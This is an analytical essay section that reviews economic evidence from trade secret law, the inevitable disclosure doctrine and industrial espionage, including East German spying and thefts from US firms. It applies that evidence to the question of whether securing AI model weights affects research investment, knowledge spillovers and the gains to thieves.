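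## Natural experiments with other secrets: trade secret law and industrial espionage

Nobody has measured whether securing model weights changes how much companies spend on AI, but economists have studied older secrets, such as chip designs and chemical processes. Their work offers some evidence on whether protection makes owners invest more, whether it stops companies from learning from one another, and whether thieves give up their own research.

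Much of this work relies on natural experiments, in which a change such as a new law affects some companies and not others, for reasons that have little to do with their research. Suppose two groups of similar companies each spend $100 million on research. After some states pass a law, spending rises to $110 million among companies in those states and to $107 million among companies elsewhere. The first group would probably have added $7 million anyway, so the law's effect is about $3 million. The method fails if the two groups' spending would have grown at different rates without the law, for example because states passed it when their companies were booming.

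### Whether owners invest more

From 1981, American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times, and it strengthened legal protection more in some states than in others, which created something close to a natural experiment. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) compared an index of this protection with companies' research spending between 1979 and 1998. The act was associated with 3.2 percent more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1 percent more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Spending did not change significantly at makers of soap or industrial machinery. It rose among larger companies and those in high-tech industries, two groups that include the leading AI developers.

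An increase of 3 percent is small. If AI progress rose in proportion to spending, a model that would have taken 12 months would take about 11.7 (12/1.03), arriving about ten days sooner. With diminishing returns, the gain would be smaller.

Actual thefts seem to have much larger effects. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known attempts to steal American companies' secrets, about four fifths of them for China's benefit. It compares the targeted companies with others in the same industry. After a successful theft, revenue fell by about 40 percent within five years. Research spending fell by a similar amount, but more gradually.

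In 38 cases the theft failed. For instance, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded its secrets, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. Failed thefts did no visible harm to the companies, which makes it less likely that spies had picked companies that were about to shrink.

The research figure is much less certain than the revenue figure. Kao and Tadepalli couldn't statistically separate the change in research spending after successful thefts from the change after failed ones. A company with weak security may also be badly run in other ways, which would make it both easier to rob and more likely to decline. Economists can study only the thefts that somebody detected and reported. Glennon, Gross and Sheer had gathered 243 cases but still listed the effect on private research as unknown in *The Effects of Foreign IP Theft on U.S. Firms and Innovation*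 (2021).

Both results suggest that protection raises the owner's investment, and the 3 and 40 percent figures may be consistent. The 3 percent figure is the effect of a law, which only changes the chance of a theft, while the 40 percent figure is the effect of a successful theft. If better protection saved one company in ten from a theft that would have cut its research by 40 percent, average research spending would be about 4 percent higher. The one in ten is an invented number, so the close match with Png's 3 percent is partly luck.

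But theft doesn't always hurt the owner. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied East German spying on West Germany between 1970 and 1989. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they found that the spying had no effect on productivity growth in West German industry. They point out that East and West German companies hardly competed for the same customers.

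A government that secretly uses a stolen model for hacking or weapons research is more like East Germany than like a commercial rival. Keeping the model from that government might preserve a strategic lead without giving the company that developed it much more reason to invest.

### Whether companies learn less from one another

To get a patent, an inventor has to publish how the invention works. A company that trusts the law to protect its secrets needs patents less, so other companies have less to read about its inventions. Png's companion study, *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), found that the Uniform Trade Secrets Act was associated with 38.6 percent fewer patents.

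States might have passed the act because of changes in local patenting, so Png also used each state's adoption of three other uniform laws to predict when it would pass the act. A state that readily adopts uniform laws on other subjects would probably adopt this one too, regardless of what its companies were patenting. The result suggests that stronger protection can reduce what companies publish far more than it raises what they spend on research.

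Another legal change, the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, restricted people rather than documents. It lets a judge temporarily stop someone from joining a competitor if they could not do the new job without using their old employer's secrets. In the landmark case, William Redmond, a sports drink manager at PepsiCo, accepted a job at its competitor Quaker in 1994. He had never signed a noncompete agreement, but a court kept him out of the new job for about five months.

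Courts adopted this doctrine in some states and rejected it in others. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) tracked the patents of 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited more often.

| Comparison | Change after courts adopted the doctrine |
| --- | --- |
| Each inventor's weighted patents, two to four years later | Down 4 to 6 percent |
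| The same, for Illinois against seven Midwestern states | Down about 7 percent |
| Citations per patent, for products with few components | Down about 5 percent |
| Citations per patent, for products with many components | No clear change |
| Weighted patents for whole states | Down about 25 percent |

The last figure is not very reliable, because states whose courts rejected the doctrine showed a fall of about the same size, even though nothing had changed for their inventors. The figures for individual inventors don't have this problem. They barely changed when Contigiani and colleagues left out California, and other statistical methods also showed a decline, sometimes a much larger one. But only a handful of states adopted the doctrine during the study, and by the fifth year the effect was no longer statistically significant.

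Inventors could receive fewer patents because their companies kept more inventions secret, not because they invented less. Comparing simple and complex products helps distinguish these explanations. A drug may depend on one or two patents, which its maker won't readily give up, so a decline there probably reflects less valuable inventions. A computer contains many patentable parts, and its maker can keep some secret while patenting the rest. Contigiani and colleagues found the clearest decline in the simple group, so secrecy alone doesn't seem to explain it. In the complex group, which in their study includes computers and electronics, the average invention did not become less influential.

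The researchers expected inventors to combine fewer unfamiliar ideas if they couldn't move between companies, but found no sign that this happened. The evidence better fits the explanation that inventors have less reason to impress competitors if they can't leave to take a better job with one. Their patents also became useful in a wider range of fields, as if the inventors were trying to appeal to employers the doctrine didn't cover.

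These findings could be consistent with Png's, even though Png linked one kind of protection to more research and these link another to less innovation. Png measured research spending, while these findings are based on patents, which are part of what that spending produces. Inventors who have lost their bargaining power may produce less from the same budget. The two studies also examined different laws. When Contigiani and colleagues added Png's index of legal protection to their analysis, their result hardly changed, so both effects could exist in the same state.

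Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that companies became more secretive after being robbed. The companies filed no fewer patents for each dollar of research, were no less likely to patent with inventors in China, hired as many Chinese science graduates relative to their revenue, and stayed in the Chinese market. The results for a combined measure of openness rule out all but a tiny decline. But Kao and Tadepalli couldn't observe internal access controls, which are the response most like weight security, so robbed companies may have locked up their most valuable files while staying open in everything the study measured.

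### Whether theft replaces the thief's own research

East Germany provides the best evidence on what a thief gains, because its spy service kept unusually good records. The records list 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West. Glitz and Meyersson used keywords to assign most of these to 16 industries, then tested whether industries that received more information, relative to their size, caught up faster with West Germany over the next three years. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

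Spies may have concentrated on industries where East Germany already expected to catch up, which would make spying look more useful than it was. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the information they would expect from informants already active in 1970. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods produced estimates at least as large as the original one. If the results simply reflected West German industry speeding up or slowing down, the stolen information might also have been connected with West Germany's lead over other developed countries, but the researchers found no consistent connection.

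Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version of their paper put the loss at 6.3 percentage points on a gap of 189 percent, or only 2 or 3 percent. The finding that spying helped East Germany is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much it helped. Most of the benefit came from a few valuable pieces of information, and industries whose technology was close to West Germany's gained the most.

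Spying also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. Glitz and Meyersson found that industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. This evidence is imperfect, because a country may avoid patents that would reveal what it has copied. But it is consistent with the work of the historian Macrakis, who argued from the spy service's files that the service's secrecy clashed with the openness that good research needs. Macrakis considered the programme a failure overall, whereas Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success because productivity still rose.

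An example with invented numbers shows how both could be partly right. Suppose a follower steals a model and jumps forward six months, but then cuts its own research by a fifth, so it makes 0.2 months less progress each month. After 30 months (6/0.2), it has lost the whole gain, unless it steals again. In this example, weight security would slow the follower at first but might leave it a stronger competitor later.

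Theft can also support research rather than replace it. East Germany's leaders wanted their country to lead the world in computing, and they put large sums into microchips while their spies targeted IBM and Siemens. In November 1986, the head of the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the spy service for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988, informants delivered parts of what he had asked for, and this material supported a large research programme that already existed.

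More recent evidence on what thieves gain is less clear. Kao and Tadepalli found no visible rise in China's exports in the industries where thefts had succeeded, while American exports fell by 40 percent over ten years. The lack of a visible rise seems to conflict with East Germany's gains, but a Chinese company might sell its copies at home, and export figures don't include domestic sales. Chinese exports did rise in industries where the thefts had failed, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without espionage. The American figure isn't settled either, since a draft by Kao and Tadepalli (2025) from less than three months earlier put the fall at 60 percent.

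### Legal protection and technical protection

Trade secret law helps a company mainly after a theft, by letting it sue. That may deter a departing engineer or a domestic competitor, but a foreign spy agency has little to fear from an American court. Weight security is meant to prevent theft by anyone, so Png's 3 percent could be too low for a company whose main worry is a foreign government.

The estimate could also be too high. Trade secrets law already protects AI developers, so weight security would only add to existing protection. Because the law protects a secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it, companies already have a legal reason to take some precautions. Strict security could also slow research by making researchers wait for approval before they run an experiment, which trade secrets law doesn't do. If it slowed research by 10 percent and raised spending by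 3 percent, the company would still make less progress.

Companies in research-heavy industries seem to invest a little more when their secrets are safer. The direction of this effect also applies to securing AI model weights, since nothing about locks and encryption suggests that the incentive would reverse, but the size of the increase doesn't carry over.

### A finished product and know-how

The doctrine that kept Redmond from working at Quaker concerns what employees know. Weight security doesn't prevent anyone from changing jobs, so the 4 to 6 percent decline among inventors is very weak evidence of its effects. The decline is better evidence of the effects of keeping ideas secret, such as through rules that stop researchers from discussing their work or joining a competitor. It may not apply directly to those rules either, because many leading American developers are in California,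 whose courts rejected the doctrine in 1944.

The fall in patents doesn't transfer well to model weights either. Companies don't publish the weights of their closed models, so securing them better doesn't reduce what competitors can read. Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, point out that access to an invention depends partly on how visible it is, as well as on whether the inventor discloses it. Every customer can still see a closed model's answers, which makes distillation possible.

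The difference between stolen documents and stolen weights matters most for the thief. East German engineers who received documents about a chip still had to work out how to manufacture it, but a stolen model runs as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips, so a thief might gain more quickly than East Germany did. The pattern of gains would probably be similar, since a weight file is a single valuable item and companies near the frontier are best placed to build on one.

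The finding about the thief's own research is much less likely to apply to AI models. A stolen chip design couldn't help invent the next chip, but a stolen AI model can write code and help run experiments. It might replace the thief's researchers, as spying seems to have done in East Germany, or make each of them more productive. A gain in productivity becomes more likely as models do more AI research.

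### A few dominant companies

Averages over hundreds of companies may not describe a handful of AI developers. Kao and Tadepalli found that theft reduced research only in industries with many competitors. In industries that a few companies dominate, the victims lost revenue but kept up their research, presumably because they still made enough profit to pay for it. Theft also reduced revenue most in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a single technology may stay valuable for longer.

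Stealing one frontier AI model should damage its owner's research less than the 40 percent average suggests, because the industry is concentrated, spends heavily on research and replaces its models quickly. Preventing the theft would therefore speed up that research by less. This reasoning is weaker for a developer that funds research with investors' money instead of profits, because investors could leave after a serious theft.

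Png's results suggest the opposite, since larger companies responded more to legal protection. A developer may therefore invest slightly more before any theft if it feels safe, but continue its research after one. Neither study suggests that weight security would greatly change how much a leading company spends.

### States that want more than profit

Spies favour technologies with military uses. In the draft by Kao and Tadepalli, 88 percent of the targeted industries made products with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47 percent of industries in general. A government that wants AI for its armed forces won't necessarily respond to better security the way a soap maker or a computer company responds to a new law. It may spend far more on its own research if it can no longer steal.

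East Germany is the only one of these cases in which a state was the main actor, and its circumstances were unusual. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, the Barcelona School of Economics' summary of the research, mentions East Germany's planned economy, the Western trade embargo, and the changes in spying since then. It suggests that the findings may still apply to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

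The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, much as the embargo restricted East Germany's access to Western technology. But Chinese developers depend less on theft because they can also use open-weight models and distillation, while East Germany had few other ways to get Western technology. Chinese developers also have far more money and talent than East Germany had.

Critics of weight security worry most that two rivals will speed up because neither can steal from the other, and none of these studies measures that response. The companies in Png's research weren't racing one another to a technology that might decide a war. East Germany kept its spies in the West until the Cold War ended, so we don't know whether it would have spent more on research without them. The theoretical link between theft and the incentive to race therefore remains untested between governments, where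 it matters most.
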